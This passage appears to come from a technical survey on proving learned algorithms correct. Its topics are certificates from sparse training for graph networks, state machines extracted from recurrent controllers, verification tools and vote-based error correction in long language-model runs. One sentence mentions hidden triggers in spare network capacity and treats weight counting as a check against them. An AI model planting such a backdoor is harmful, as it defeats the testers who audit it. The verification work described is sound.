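Infinitely wide networks also don't exist, and the theorem requires thousands of finite ones even when l or D is below 10. The researchers had the resources to train networks only for the message-passing task. On all trees with seven nodes, a large enough group of networks reached 100% accuracy, and that group was far smaller than the theorem requires. For the other algorithms, they computed the infinite-width average directly and tested it on 100 random graphs per algorithm, each with at most seven nodes. It made no errors.

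### A low training loss as a certificate

For one type of network, the training loss can serve as a certificate. *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths* (Nerem, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies networks in which each node keeps the smallest message from its neighbours. Similarly, in each round of the Bellman–Ford algorithm, a node takes the smallest sum of a neighbour's distance and the length of the connecting edge.

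The first network has only five adjustable numbers and is trained on eight paths with one or two edges each. Its output on these paths follows one of four linear formulas, depending on which of its units are active, and the eight paths rule out the wrong formulas. If the network's error is below ε/20 at every node of the eight paths, then on any graph its output after one round differs from the correct distance x by at most εx + ε.

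Larger networks have more freedom, so a small error on a few graphs is not enough. Nerem and colleagues therefore add a penalty η for every non-zero weight:

loss = average error on the training graphs + η · (number of non-zero weights).

Suppose the network should carry out K rounds of Bellman–Ford. It has L layers, and each layer contains small networks that are m layers deep. The proof has four steps.

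1. The network can carry out the K rounds perfectly with q = mL + mK + K non-zero weights, so a loss of ηq is possible.
2. The researchers chose some training graphs so that a network with fewer than q non-zero weights makes large errors on them. The lowest possible loss is therefore ηq.
3. If the loss is within ε of this minimum, and ε is smaller than η, the network has exactly q non-zero weights, because one more would add η.
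4. With so few weights, the network reduces to K simple updates with two adjustable numbers each. The remaining training graphs, which are all paths, force these numbers close to the correct values.

The output is then within a factor of 1 ± Mε of the correct distance on every graph, whatever its size, where M is the number of nodes the source can reach in the training graphs. If all edge lengths are whole numbers, rounding the output gives the exact distance as long as that distance is below 1/(2Mε).

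The penalty matters because it rules out spare capacity, such as the one extra gate that can give a circuit a hidden trigger. The tester counts the non-zero weights to confirm that the network has no spare capacity for a trigger, and a handful of small graphs is then enough. The tester needs access to the weights because the number of non-zero weights can't be determined from the network's answers alone.

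Training cannot easily minimise a count, so Nerem and colleagues penalised the total size of the weights instead. On 200 test graphs with up to 200 nodes, the relative error was 0.006 with the penalty and 0.288 without it. They report that the trained network's loss was low enough for the theorem to apply. They also ran the two-round network three times in a row to get six rounds. On graphs of 1,000 nodes, the error was 0.004 with the penalty and 0.095 without it.

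*Learning to Execute Graph Algorithms Exactly with Graph Neural Networks* points out that the theorem does not guarantee that ordinary training will reach such a low loss. But the tester can compute the loss after training and reject the network if the loss is too high.

Wittig, Vasileiou and colleagues (2026), in *Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?*, extend this approach to other algorithms, including minimum spanning trees and the knapsack problem. Their penalty limits how fast the network's output can change as its input changes. They choose training inputs so that every possible input x is within a distance r of some training input x′. If f is the network and g the correct function, then

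|f(x) − g(x)| ≤ |f(x) − f(x′)| + |f(x′) − g(x′)| + |g(x′) − g(x)|.

The penalty keeps the first term small, training keeps the second small, and the third is small because g also changes slowly. A finite training set can therefore limit the error on graphs of every size, provided that every graph is within r of some training input. A smaller permitted error requires a smaller r and usually many more training inputs, although a more detailed analysis shows that a much smaller set is enough for Bellman–Ford. Wittig and colleagues also prove that standard graph neural networks cannot learn some algorithms, because these networks cannot distinguish certain graphs that need different answers.

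## Can the learned algorithm be extracted as a state machine and proved correct?

Most recurrent networks neither clear their memory nor round it to a few fixed states, so a tester has no finite table of cases to check. But if a network has learned an algorithm with 20 states, its memory should keep returning to about 20 small regions, one for each state. A tester could then write down a state machine with those states and prove it correct.

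Papazov and colleagues extracted state machines from trained networks for addition, multiplication and a program that runs other programs, and proved the machines correct. Their proofs cover inputs of every length and need no resets. But the proofs apply to the trained networks only if the networks keep behaving like the extracted machines on runs that nobody has tried.

### Learning from an expert's actions

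The environment is a grid without edges, where each cell is blank or contains one symbol. At each step, the controller receives the symbol in its current cell, writes a symbol there, and then either stops or moves one cell left, right, up or down. For addition, the grid starts with a sum such as 101 + 11 written in one row, and only the answer should remain at the end.

The researchers wrote an expert controller by hand for each task and trained a network on its traces. A trace records the symbol observed, the symbol written and the move at every step, but not the expert's internal state, so the network has to learn what to remember. The traces for a Neural Programmer-Interpreter provide more supervision, because they also identify the current subprogram and so determine when the memory is reset.

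Traces still contain much more information than answers. E. Mark Gold proved in 1967 that no method can learn every computable function from inputs and outputs alone, however many examples it receives. Papazov and Flammarion showed in earlier work that a method can do so from traces of this kind, at least with unlimited time and examples.

The network's memory is a list h of d numbers. Each symbol x has three tables of trained weights, A[x], B[x] and C[x]. When the controller observes the symbol x, it computes

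new memory = A[x] · h,

scores for each symbol it could write = B[x] · h,

scores for each move = C[x] · h,

and takes the symbol and the move with the highest scores. Every finite-state machine with d states fits this design. For parity, the memory could be (1, 0) for "even" and (0, 1) for "odd". The table A[0] would leave the memory unchanged, and A[1] would swap its two numbers.

A trained network is rarely this tidy. Many different sets of weights produce the same actions, and in most of them each state corresponds to an arbitrary list of numbers, so the state machine has to be extracted.

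The binary adder has 11 numbers in its memory and 891 weights. It learned from 25 traces: the four sums of single digits and 21 random sums of numbers with up to three digits.

### Runs of 50 million steps

The best adders passed the tests described earlier at 5,000 digits, and the best multipliers passed them at 1,000 digits. Adding two numbers made of 5,000 ones each takes 50,070,010 steps, and multiplying two numbers made of 1,000 ones each takes about 15 million steps.

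In these tests, the network received observations from the expert's run instead of its own. This makes no difference as long as every action matches, because the same actions lead to the same observations. A small exception applies to some of the networks, for which the researchers computed many steps in parallel. This can round numbers differently from running the network one step at a time.

Training did not always succeed. In one comparison, all nine binary adders were right on random 5,000-digit pairs, but only five were also right on numbers made of one repeated digit. For decimal multiplication, two of nine passed both tests at 1,000 digits.

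The most ambitious task was to learn a *universal interpreter* for Turing machines. A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a finite table of rules. In this task, the grid holds both the rule table and the tape, and the controller has to look up each rule and carry it out. It can place three bookmarks and jump to them instead of walking between the table and the tape.

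A network with 4,335 weights learned this from 75 traces of five Turing machines running on inputs of at most five symbols. The network then correctly ran all five machines on inputs of 500 symbols, and also five machines that were not in the training data, including one that copies its input and one that reverses it. The longest of these runs took 15,316,822 steps. A user can give the network a new program by writing a different rule table on the grid, without changing any weights.

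These tests are impressive, but no general method can calculate how long a test must be to suffice for controllers with an unlimited grid. The researchers therefore turned to extraction.

### Extraction by grouping similar memories

The first extraction method needs only recordings of the network at work.

1. Run the network on sample inputs. At every step, record the memory before and after, the symbol observed and the action taken.
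2. Link any two recorded memories that are within a distance ε of each other. Each connected group becomes one state of the machine.
3. Look for conflicts. If two memories in the same group led to different actions on the same symbol, the groups are too coarse, so halve ε and return to step 2.
4. If memories in one group led to several different groups on the same symbol, merge those groups and look for conflicts again.
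5. When no conflicts remain, merge any states whose recorded behaviour is identical.

The extracted state machine reproduces every recorded run. If a certain symbol never occurred in a certain state in any run, the machine has no transition for it.

The researchers also added the recorded runs one at a time to see when the machine stopped changing. It last changed at the fourth of 100 runs for binary addition, the 23rd of 100 for the universal interpreter, and the 1,870th of 2,000 for decimal multiplication.

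### Extraction from transition probabilities

The second method changes the network so that its weights are easier to interpret. Each column of the three tables now contains positive numbers that add up to 1. An entry of A[x] can then serve as the probability of going from one state to another after observing x.

After ordinary training, the researchers continue for another 5,000 updates with an added penalty. For a column with entries p₁, p₂, and so on, it is

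1 − (p₁² + p₂² + …).

The penalty is 0 if one entry is 1 and the rest are 0, and 0.5 if two entries share the probability equally. Its weight rises from 0.00001 to 100,000 during these updates, which pushes nearly all the probability in each column onto a single entry. The extracted machine takes the most probable next state, symbol and move in every case, a step called *argmax*.

This method needs no sample runs and gives the machine a transition for every symbol in every state. However, these networks are harder to train. They failed to fit even very small training sets for decimal addition and multiplication, which limited the method to the two binary tasks and the interpreter.

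### Proving that the machine is correct

Each proof shows that an extracted machine takes the same actions as the expert on every valid input. For arithmetic, the proof also shows that the expert leaves the right answer on the grid.

The binary adder is the simplest case. The expert places a marker in the row below the first number, under its last digit. It takes the last digit of the second number, erases it, and carries it left along the lower row to the marker. There it adds the digit to the number above, passing a carry to the left if necessary. It then moves the marker one place to the left and fetches the next digit. If A is the first number and b₀, b₁, … are the digits of the second from right to left, then after k rounds the first number has become

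A + b₀ + 2b₁ + 4b₂ + … + 2^(k−1) · b₍k−1₎.

This is true at the start, and each round adds the next term. When the second number runs out of digits, the total is the sum. The expert then removes the marker and the plus sign and stops.

The extracted machine has different states from the expert, so the proof needs a way to compare them. It divides the expert's run into 27 *phases*, such as "carrying a 0 to the left" or "passing on a carry". For each phase, it lists the symbols that the expert can observe and the states that the extracted machine can be in. A single check takes one phase, one of its listed states and one of its possible symbols. It confirms that

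- the expert and the machine write the same symbol,
- they make the same move, and
- the machine's next state is on the list for the next phase.

For example, when the expert starts carrying a 0 to the left, the machine from the first method is in state 12. Both read a blank, leave it blank and move left. The machine then enters state 13, which is on the list for the next phase.

State 12 has a transition only for a blank, so the machine would get stuck if it read the marker in that state. The proof has to show that this never happens. The digit always starts n + 1 columns to the right of the marker, where n is the number of digits in the second number. Since n is at least 1, the first two cells on the way are always blank.

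Induction over the steps then shows that the expert and the machine agree on runs of every length, as in the proof for the recursive NPI. If they have agreed so far, they observe the same symbol, and one of the checks shows that they take the same action and reach the same next phase.

Papazov and colleagues give eight proofs of this kind. The table lists the number of states in each machine and the number of checks in its proof.

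| Task | Expert | Machine from grouped memories | Machine from probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary addition | 11 states | 22 states, 50 checks | 17 states, 52 checks |
| Binary multiplication | 32 states | 61 states, 130 checks | 52 states, 201 checks |
| Decimal addition | 19 states | 52 states, 266 checks | – |
| Decimal multiplication | 108 states | 182 states, 1,509 checks | – |
| Universal interpreter | 15 states | 44 states, 160 checks | 28 states, 162 checks |

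GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, generated the proofs, and the researchers verified them. A program does the finite checks. The arguments that the phases cover every possible run, such as the one about the distance to the marker, are ordinary written mathematics.

The arithmetic proofs cover numbers of any length, including numbers of different lengths and numbers with leading zeros. The interpreter proofs cover every Turing machine that uses the symbols 0, 1 and blank. If the simulated machine never stops, the extracted interpreter and the expert stay in agreement forever.

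The interpreter extracted by the first method has no transition for a blank at the start, so it can't run on an empty input, and its theorem excludes that case. All the runs used to extract it had inputs of five symbols. The interpreter extracted from probabilities handles empty inputs correctly.

### From the machine back to the network

Anyone who only needs the algorithm can now run the extracted machine and discard the network. To prove the network itself correct, a tester also has to show that it always acts like the machine.

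For the first method, it is enough that no further run on a valid input would change the extracted machine, because the machine then describes everything the network does on valid inputs. The evidence for this comes from finitely many runs. For binary addition, the last 96 of the 100 runs left the machine unchanged. By the Rule of Three, this supports only the claim that fewer than about 3% of similar runs would change it, and those runs used numbers of at most ten digits. For decimal multiplication, only the last 130 of the 2,000 runs left the machine unchanged.

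The condition for the second method concerns *leakage*, the total difference between the network's actual memory and its ideal memory. If the machine is in its third state, the ideal memory is 1 in the third place and 0 everywhere else. Let ε be the largest leakage in any run and ρ the largest rounding error in a score. Let μ be the smallest margin by which the right action outscores any other when the memory is ideal.

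Leakage can reduce this margin by at most ε, because every entry in the tables is between 0 and 1. Rounding can lower the right score by ρ and raise a wrong one by ρ. The network therefore always takes the right action if

ε + 2ρ < μ.

After the extra training, the margin is almost 1. In both arithmetic networks, the largest entry in every column is more than 1 − 0.00000012. But leakage can build up over a run. Ignoring rounding, each step adds at most 0.00000024, so in the worst case the leakage could reach 1 after about four million steps, and a 5,000-digit sum can take 50 million steps.

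The actual leakage may be much smaller, since probability that strays into a wrong state can return to the right one a few steps later. Longer training with a stronger penalty also shrinks the stray probabilities to the smallest positive numbers a computer can store. But covering runs of every length requires either a proof that leakage stops growing or stray probabilities of exactly zero. Replacing the weights with exact 0s and 1s would make the stray probabilities zero, but the result is just the extracted machine written as a network.

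Both conditions are stricter than necessary. A network might still choose every action correctly after its memory drifts into a region that the sample never reached. The researchers report no run in which a network and its proved machine disagreed, but that again covers only the runs they tried.

### Extraction as a way to find errors

Researchers have extracted state machines from recurrent networks since the 1990s, mostly to understand the networks. One early method divides the range of each number in the network's memory into equal intervals and treats every combination of intervals as a state. Even with two intervals per number, a memory of 50 numbers has 2^50 possible states.

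In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) tested an existing extraction method on networks that hold 50 or more numbers in memory. After 1,000 seconds, that method had not produced a complete state machine, and its partial machines often had more than 60,000 states. Their own method usually found a small machine within 30 seconds.

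It uses L-star, a learning algorithm by Dana Angluin that builds a state machine by asking a teacher two kinds of question. The first is whether a given string should be accepted. The second is whether a proposed machine is right and, if not, on which string it fails. The tester can answer the first kind by running the network on the string, but can't answer the second this way because that would require comparing the network and the machine on infinitely many strings.

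Weiss and colleagues check approximately whether the proposed machine matches the network, using a rough map of the network's memory that starts as a single region. Their algorithm explores the map and the machine side by side until the two give different results for some string, then runs the network on that string. If the network's result differs from the machine's, the string is a counterexample, and L-star uses it to improve the machine. Otherwise the map was too rough, and the algorithm splits one of its regions.

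Every counterexample found this way is genuine. But the search ends when the map and the machine agree, and Weiss and colleagues point out that this does not prove that the network agrees with them. *A Verified Implementation of the L\*-Algorithm in Lean* (2026) proves that L-star always finishes if a finite-state machine can recognise the teacher's language and the teacher's counterexamples are genuine. A rough map meets the second condition, but it may miss a counterexample that exists.

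The method was very good at exposing faulty networks. One network had learned to recognise simple email addresses and made no errors on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. Within seconds, the method found that the network also accepted "25.net" and "5x.nem", which contain no @ sign. A random search found no errors in 400 seconds. Another network had a perfect score on about 44,000 strings of letters and brackets, but the method found that it accepted a string with unbalanced brackets.

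When a network had learned its task well, extraction often recovered the right rule. In 36 of 54 experiments with randomly generated languages, the method extracted a machine identical to the one that had defined the training data. In one of the others, it stopped too early and returned a two-state machine that matched the network poorly, which would have misled a tester who trusted the result.

*Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle, 2025) extends the approach to networks whose inputs come from a very large or infinite alphabet. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) extracts a machine from a parity-trained network by merging memories that the network no longer distinguishes.

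### Programs extracted from transformers

A transformer has no single memory that it updates at each step, so researchers usually try to extract a program from it instead of a state machine. One approach restricts the transformer before training. In a *Transformer Program*, each attention head must learn a definite rule for which positions to read, and other parts must learn lookup tables, so a tool can convert the trained network into Python code.

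*What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (Lee, Oozeer and Quirke, 2026) tested such programs on nine tasks. In one, the program has to label each symbol in a list with the number of times it occurs. The program got every answer in a random test right but failed on a list of seven 4s. Its code showed that it counted to seven correctly but answered 6 because 7 wasn't among the available labels, since the training data had never required that answer.

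Another version of this program failed on 42 of the 335,922 possible lists of up to seven symbols. The researchers added training examples with larger counts and retrained it five times, and all five new versions were right on every list. This proves them correct only for lists of up to seven symbols. For a related task, an automatic solver took about 100 minutes to check the programs on lists of six symbols and hadn't finished checking lists of seven after eight hours.

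Extraction can also produce code that behaves differently from the network. During training, a Transformer Program may mix several rules, and the conversion to code keeps only the strongest. One addition model got 90.5% of answers right before conversion, but the code extracted from it got 14.2%, so a proof about that code would reveal very little about the original model.

Readable code can be hard to understand, too. Two of the programs rank symbols by how often they occur, and each has more than 2,000 lines. Lee and colleagues could explain individual errors in them but could not recover the full algorithm.

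Ordinary transformers sometimes yield much simpler programs. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) extracts short programs from transformers that had each learned a single artificial task and still worked on longer inputs than they were trained on. RASP is a programming language designed to match what transformers can compute. According to *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), that paper's method first rewrites the whole network as a RASP program, then removes parts while testing whether the rest is sufficient. *Weights to Code* (2026) extracts programs of 20 to 30 lines from a restricted transformer and measures how far their outputs are from the correct ones. Such measurements cover only the inputs tried, so they don't prove that a program matches its network.

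### Proofs about the original network

For some small networks, researchers have proved that the extracted description matches the network exactly. *Learning Programs as Neural Networks for Generalization and Reuse* used an automatic checker to prove 96 trained networks equivalent to their targets. One network, for example, has to decide whether a person in a family tree has a father.

The first step divides all possible inputs into a finite number of cases and, for each case, calculates an interval that must contain the network's final score. A person without a father gets a score between −8.4355 and −8.4354, and a person with one gets a score between 15.3924 and 15.3925. A positive score means yes, so the network follows the rule "there is someone who is this person's father" on family trees of every size. The second step proves that this rule is equivalent to the target.

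This works because each of these networks runs for a small, fixed number of steps, however large the family tree or graph is, so small deviations cannot build up as they might in a 50-million-step addition. The proof assumes exact arithmetic and so does not cover rounding errors, although only very large ones could change the sign of these scores.

The available proofs for ordinary transformers establish less. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) studies small one-layer transformers that learned to output the largest of several numbers. Running such a model on every input gives its exact accuracy but takes the most computation. The paper uses an understanding of how the model works to prove a lower bound on its accuracy with less computation.

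*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes a verifier program that takes a model's weights and an explanation of the model, and returns a worst-case bound on the model's performance. A poor explanation leads to a weaker bound or a longer proof. The bound applies to the original network, whereas the proofs for the extracted controllers apply to it only under a further assumption. But a proof that a model is right at least 95% of the time, for example, still allows it to be wrong up to 5% of the time.

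The main obstacle is that small errors without any pattern compound. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), a successor that tries to automate the proofs, shows how. It starts from a *crosscoder*, a second network trained to describe what happens in every layer of a model with a shared set of features. The description is never exact. If it is off by at most e in one layer, then in the next layer it is off by at most

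K · e + d,

where K is the most by which the layer can magnify a difference and d is the new error introduced there. If every layer can double a difference, an error in the first layer may be 512 times as large by the tenth. For the small language models in these experiments, the resulting bound on the whole model was too weak to say anything about its performance. It was informative only within single layers.

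The researchers reduced one source of error by training the crosscoder so that a single feature accounts for most of each neuron's input. This raised the largest feature's average share of the input from 30% to 80%, but made the overall description about 20% less accurate. The method can't yet provide proofs for larger models, though they present it as a possible route to them.

Other recent proofs cover a limited range of inputs. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) looks for a small part of a network that provably gives the same results as the whole network throughout a region of inputs. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* notes that both this approach and compact proofs still work only on small models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) scales to pretrained transformers, but its guarantees hold only for small changes to a particular input. *BlockCert* (2025) uses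 recordings from a chosen set of prompts to extract one transformer block at a time and attach a certificate that a simple program can check.

Even a proof about the original weights may not hold for the program that runs. *TorchLean* (2026) warns that guarantees can depend on unstated assumptions about rounding, data formats and the code that runs on the graphics chip, so it defines, runs and verifies networks within Lean and marks explicitly where outside code takes over. The transfer theorem for the grid controllers likewise applies only to arithmetic that meets its conditions, so changing how the network rounds its numbers would require checking those conditions again.

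## What if a part cannot be tested on all its inputs?

Cai and colleagues acknowledge that their check is not feasible for tasks that involve images or speech. A greyscale image of 28 × 28 pixels, for example, has 256^784 possible forms, or about 10^1,888. Only a tiny fraction of these look like digits, and nobody has a rule that picks out exactly the ones that show a 7, so a tester can't list the cases that matter.

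A tester can still prove the rest of the system correct. Suppose a network adds handwritten numbers, and one part, the reader, names the digit in each image. The core receives only these names, so the usual 200 column tests prove that it adds numbers of any length correctly. The network can then give a wrong sum only if the reader misnames a digit.

*Position* (Kong, Zhang and Liu, 2026) discusses a Sudoku system called NeurASP that works this way. A neural network reads images of the given digits, and a conventional solver fills in the grid. Any solution the solver returns obeys the rules of Sudoku and matches the digits the network read. But if the network misreads a digit, the solver works on a different puzzle. That puzzle may have no solution, which reveals the mistake, or the system may return a valid solution to the wrong puzzle. A network that reads 99% of digits correctly, with independent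 errors, reads all 36 given digits of a puzzle correctly only about 70% of the time.

### What a small error rate costs over a long run

If a detector errs with probability e at each step, independently of the other steps, a run of T steps has no errors with probability

(1 − e)^T.

The longest additions that Papazov and colleagues tested took about 50 million steps. If a detector had to read an image at each of those steps, a 95% chance of success would require

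e ≈ 0.0513/T ≈ 10^(−9).

By the Rule of Three, the tester needs about 3/e, or 3 billion, random tests without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is this low. In general, they need about 58 tests for every step of the run.

| Steps in the run | Highest error rate for 95% success | Random tests without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,950 | 5,800 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 195,000 | 580,000 |
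| 1 million | 1 in 19.5 million | 58 million |
| 50 million | 1 in 975 million | 2.9 billion |

A computer that reads 10,000 images a second could run 3 billion tests in three and a half days. Knowing the right answers is harder. If the people who label the images make one mistake in 10,000, about 300,000 of the tests will have wrong labels, and a perfect reader would appear to fail each one.

Testing the detector separately doesn't reduce this number. If the whole system ran 59 times on random problems without failing, that would also support a success rate of at least 95%, and those runs would contain about 3 billion steps. Separate testing saves so much work elsewhere because the tester can check every input of each part. With random tests, the main advantage of separate testing is that the results also apply to other programs and run lengths, as long as the detector receives the same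 kind of images.

### Repeated and chosen inputs

The formula assumes that errors at different steps are independent. This is false if a run reads the same images repeatedly, because a detector without memory always gives the same answer to the same image. If a run of 50 million steps uses only 100 different images, its chance of success is (1 − e)^100, which is much higher than the formula gives. For the same reason, running the detector a million times on one image counts as a single test.

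A weaker bound holds without independence. The probability of at least one error in T steps is at most T · e, which is 5% for 50 million steps and an error rate of 10^(−9). So the 3 billion tests are still enough if the images at each step come from the same distribution as the tests.

This condition fails when something selects the inputs. Suppose a program sorts photographs by brightness. Towards the end of the sort, it mostly compares photographs that are almost equally bright, where the detector is most likely to be wrong. Random pairs contain few such comparisons, so the error rate measured on them is too low. An attacker can raise the actual error rate much further by finding one image that the detector misreads and using it in every run.

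### Proving a detector correct over a region

Instead of sampling, a tester can use a solver to prove that a detector gives the right answer on every input in some region. Many solvers use *bound propagation*, which calculates the range of values each unit in the network can take as the input varies over the region.

For example, suppose the input x can be any number from 0 to 1. Two units a and b both copy x, and the detector answers yes if the score a − b + 0.6 is positive. Since a and b are equal, the score is always 0.6 and the answer is always yes. But if the solver tracks only the range of each unit, it treats a and b as any two numbers between 0 and 1, so the score could lie anywhere from −0.4 to 1.6, which doesn't settle the answer. The solver can then split the region at 0.5. Within each half, a and b differ by at most 0.5, so the score is at least 0.1. Together, the two halves prove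 that the answer is yes for all of the infinitely many inputs. More advanced tools keep a formula for each unit as well as a range, which lets them cancel a and b, and they split the region only where the formulas are too imprecise.

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report how well current tools do this. Each problem consists of a network, a region of inputs and a requirement on the outputs. Within a time limit, the tool has to prove that the requirement holds across the region or find a counterexample. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The networks and regions varied widely in size.

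| Network | Weights | Inputs | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | Same label after small changes to between one and all of the pixels |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | Same label if no colour value changes by more than 1/255 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | Acceptable advice throughout a range of situations |
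| Safety certificates for control systems | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | Two safety conditions in every state within fixed limits |

The last row is the closest to a certificate for a detector, because its region includes every state the network is meant to handle. A detector that compares two measured numbers has only two inputs, so a solver could probably certify it over its whole input range too.

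For images, each proof covers only a region around one test image. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 colour values. If each can change by up to 2/255, one proof covers as many as 5^3,072 images, or about 10^2,147. But there are about 10^7,398 possible images of this size, so covering them all would take more than 10^5,250 proofs. The tester would also need to know the right answer in each region.

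Even these small regions are hard to verify. One set of competition problems used classifiers trained specifically to make such proofs easier. One of them labelled 83.5% of its test images correctly, but α,β-CROWN could prove for only 66% of the images that the label stays correct under changes of up to 2/255. For 6.6%, it had no result within 1,000 seconds.

Another approach is to describe the images with a generator. In one competition benchmark, the generator is a network that turns five numbers (a distance and four values for the surroundings) into a camera image of a vehicle ahead. A second network estimates the distance from the image. The tool must prove that the estimate stays close to the distance given to the generator while all five numbers vary over small ranges. Such a proof can cover realistic changes that affect many pixels at once, but it applies only to images the generator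 can produce.

If a solver proves a detector correct on a region and a tester proves the core correct, every run that stays within that region is correct, however long it is. This conclusion depends on the solver itself being correct. Of the 13 tools in the competition, eight gave at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a required counterexample. The winner did this once, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, did it 94 times. Rounding can also change the result in close cases, because many tools analyze the network as if it used exact numbers, while it actually runs with rounded ones. Ladner and colleagues list requiring tools to output proofs that others can check as a longer-term goal.

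### Voting on a million steps

A designer can also accept that a part makes mistakes and correct them during the run. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, did this with a language model solving the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. The player must move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves.

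Their system, MAKER, makes separate calls to the model for each move. Each call includes the rules, the strategy, the current position and the previous move. If the previous move was of the smallest disk, the strategy is to make the only legal move with another disk. Otherwise, the strategy is to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise. The model returns the next move and the new position. The calls for the following move start from that position, without any of the earlier text.

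For each move, MAKER collects answers until one of them has k more votes than any other. It discards answers that are unusually long or badly formatted, because these are wrong more often. Suppose each answer is right with probability p, independently of the others, and all wrong answers are the same, which is the worst case. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead. Swapping the right and wrong votes gives a sequence that ends with the wrong answer k ahead. The first sequence is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as the second. All possible sequences pair up in this way, so the right answer wins with probability

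1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

Meyerson and colleagues measured an error rate of 0.22% per step for GPT-4.1-mini, a small language model. The formula then gives these chances of an error-free run:

| Required lead k | 1,048,575 steps | 50 million steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | Below 10^(−1,000) | Practically zero |
| 2 | 0.6% | Practically zero |
| 3 | 98.9% | 59% |
| 4 | 99.998% | 99.9% |

The required lead grows only logarithmically with the number of steps, so longer runs need few extra votes per step. MAKER used a lead of 3 and completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

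### Why the error-free run is not a certificate

The model's answers are partly random, so another run could go differently. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) describes the voting as "stochastic redundancy", which makes errors rare but still possible. One successful run is weak evidence on its own, because with N = 1 the zero-failure bound shows only that the failure rate is below 95%. Even if the system always gave the same answers, the run would prove only that it solves this puzzle with 20 disks from this starting position.

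The 98.9% figure is more informative, but it assumes that every step has the same error rate and that votes are independent. Meyerson and colleagues checked for shared errors by running the model twice on 10,000 random steps, and it got no step wrong both times. However, this sample contains only about 1% of the steps, so it would probably miss a single step that the model usually gets wrong, and one such step is enough to ruin the run.

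The full run included an unusually difficult step, which took 18 votes to decide. The prompt listed each peg's disks from bottom to top, but in the wrong answers that the researchers print, the model mistook the bottom disk of one peg, number 14, for the top one and moved disk 13 onto it. The right answer eventually won, but the votes at this step were clearly much less reliable than average.

In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found a puzzle in which such steps are decisive. In Checkers Jumping, two blocks of n pieces must swap places by sliding and jumping, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. The researchers again gave the model the strategy and called the model separately for each move. The table shows how often GPT-5.2 solved the puzzle in 50 runs.

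| Pieces per block | Moves | One answer per move | Voting with a lead of 3 | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 224 | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| 15 | 255 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 16 | 288 | 4% | 96% | 100% |
| 17 | 323 | 0% | 0% | 80% |

With voting, the model always solved the puzzle with 14 pieces and never with 15, yet it nearly always solved the longer 16-piece puzzle. Most steps had almost no errors, but with 15 pieces the model was wrong more than half the time at a few of them. Voting makes errors at such steps more likely. If the right answer has a probability of 40%, it wins the vote 23% of the time when the winner needs a lead of 3, and less than 2% of the time when the winner needs a lead of 10.

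Pushkin and Abbé's own method, LEAD, first gets several answers from the model and accepts the move if they all agree. If they don't, the model predicts eight moves at a time, starting from the current and the previous position, and LEAD takes a vote among these predictions. Looking ahead often exposes a wrong move, because the move leads to contradictions later. But if the first answers all give the same wrong move, LEAD accepts it. Each decision can also depend on the previous position, so a tester has more cases to cover.

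Voting also has limits for image readers. A reader without randomness gives the same vote every time it sees the same image, so the designer needs several different readers. If three readers each have an error rate of e and err independently, a majority vote is wrong with a probability of at most about 3e². Getting this down to 10^(−9) requires an error rate of about 1 in 55,000 for each reader, which takes only about 160,000 tests to show. But this calculation assumes independence, and showing directly that two readers misread the same image less than once in a billion times would again take 3 billion tests.

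Where an exact check exists, it is better than a vote. Kong and colleagues describe a network that draws 4,096 candidate solutions for each Sudoku puzzle and selects among them by a vote. On puzzles with fewer given digits than in training, about 10.5% of its answers still broke the rules. A short program can find all of these errors by checking the rows, columns and boxes. Ordinary code could similarly check each move in Tower of Hanoi. No such program exists for checking whether a reader has named a handwritten digit correctly.

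### Can a tester check a language model one step at a time?

Testing each step separately is valid only if the tests include everything that the step depends on. A language model that carries out a long task in a single answer doesn't meet this condition, because at every step its input includes everything it has written so far.

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, studied this on tasks such as rearranging a list through a series of fixed operations. Across twelve models, accuracy without tools fell below 50% at between 19 and 31 steps. The researchers fitted a formula in which the error rate rises with the number of steps d already taken:

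error rate at step d = e₀ + g · d.

Their values for GPT-4o, an older model, are about 2% for e₀ and 0.1 percentage points for g. With these values, the chance of success falls to 50% after 22 steps, whereas with a constant error rate of 2% it would take about 34 steps. A tester who measured only the first few steps would therefore overestimate the chance of success on long runs. Guo and colleagues inferred the rise in the error rate from overall accuracy, so it is less certain than if they had measured it directly at each step. They also found that an error at one step makes an error at the next more likely.

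*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) similarly attributes failures on long tasks to an accumulation of small random errors. Even with the algorithm in the prompt, accuracy on Tower of Hanoi and other tasks declined as this explanation predicts. The models apparently had the right procedure but made mistakes carrying it out.

Dividing the work among several calls doesn't necessarily make the steps independent either. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) examines language models that work out sales tax in stages. If one stage classifies a sale wrongly, later stages may choose the wrong rate or exemption. Multiplying the stages' accuracies can therefore overestimate or underestimate the overall accuracy.

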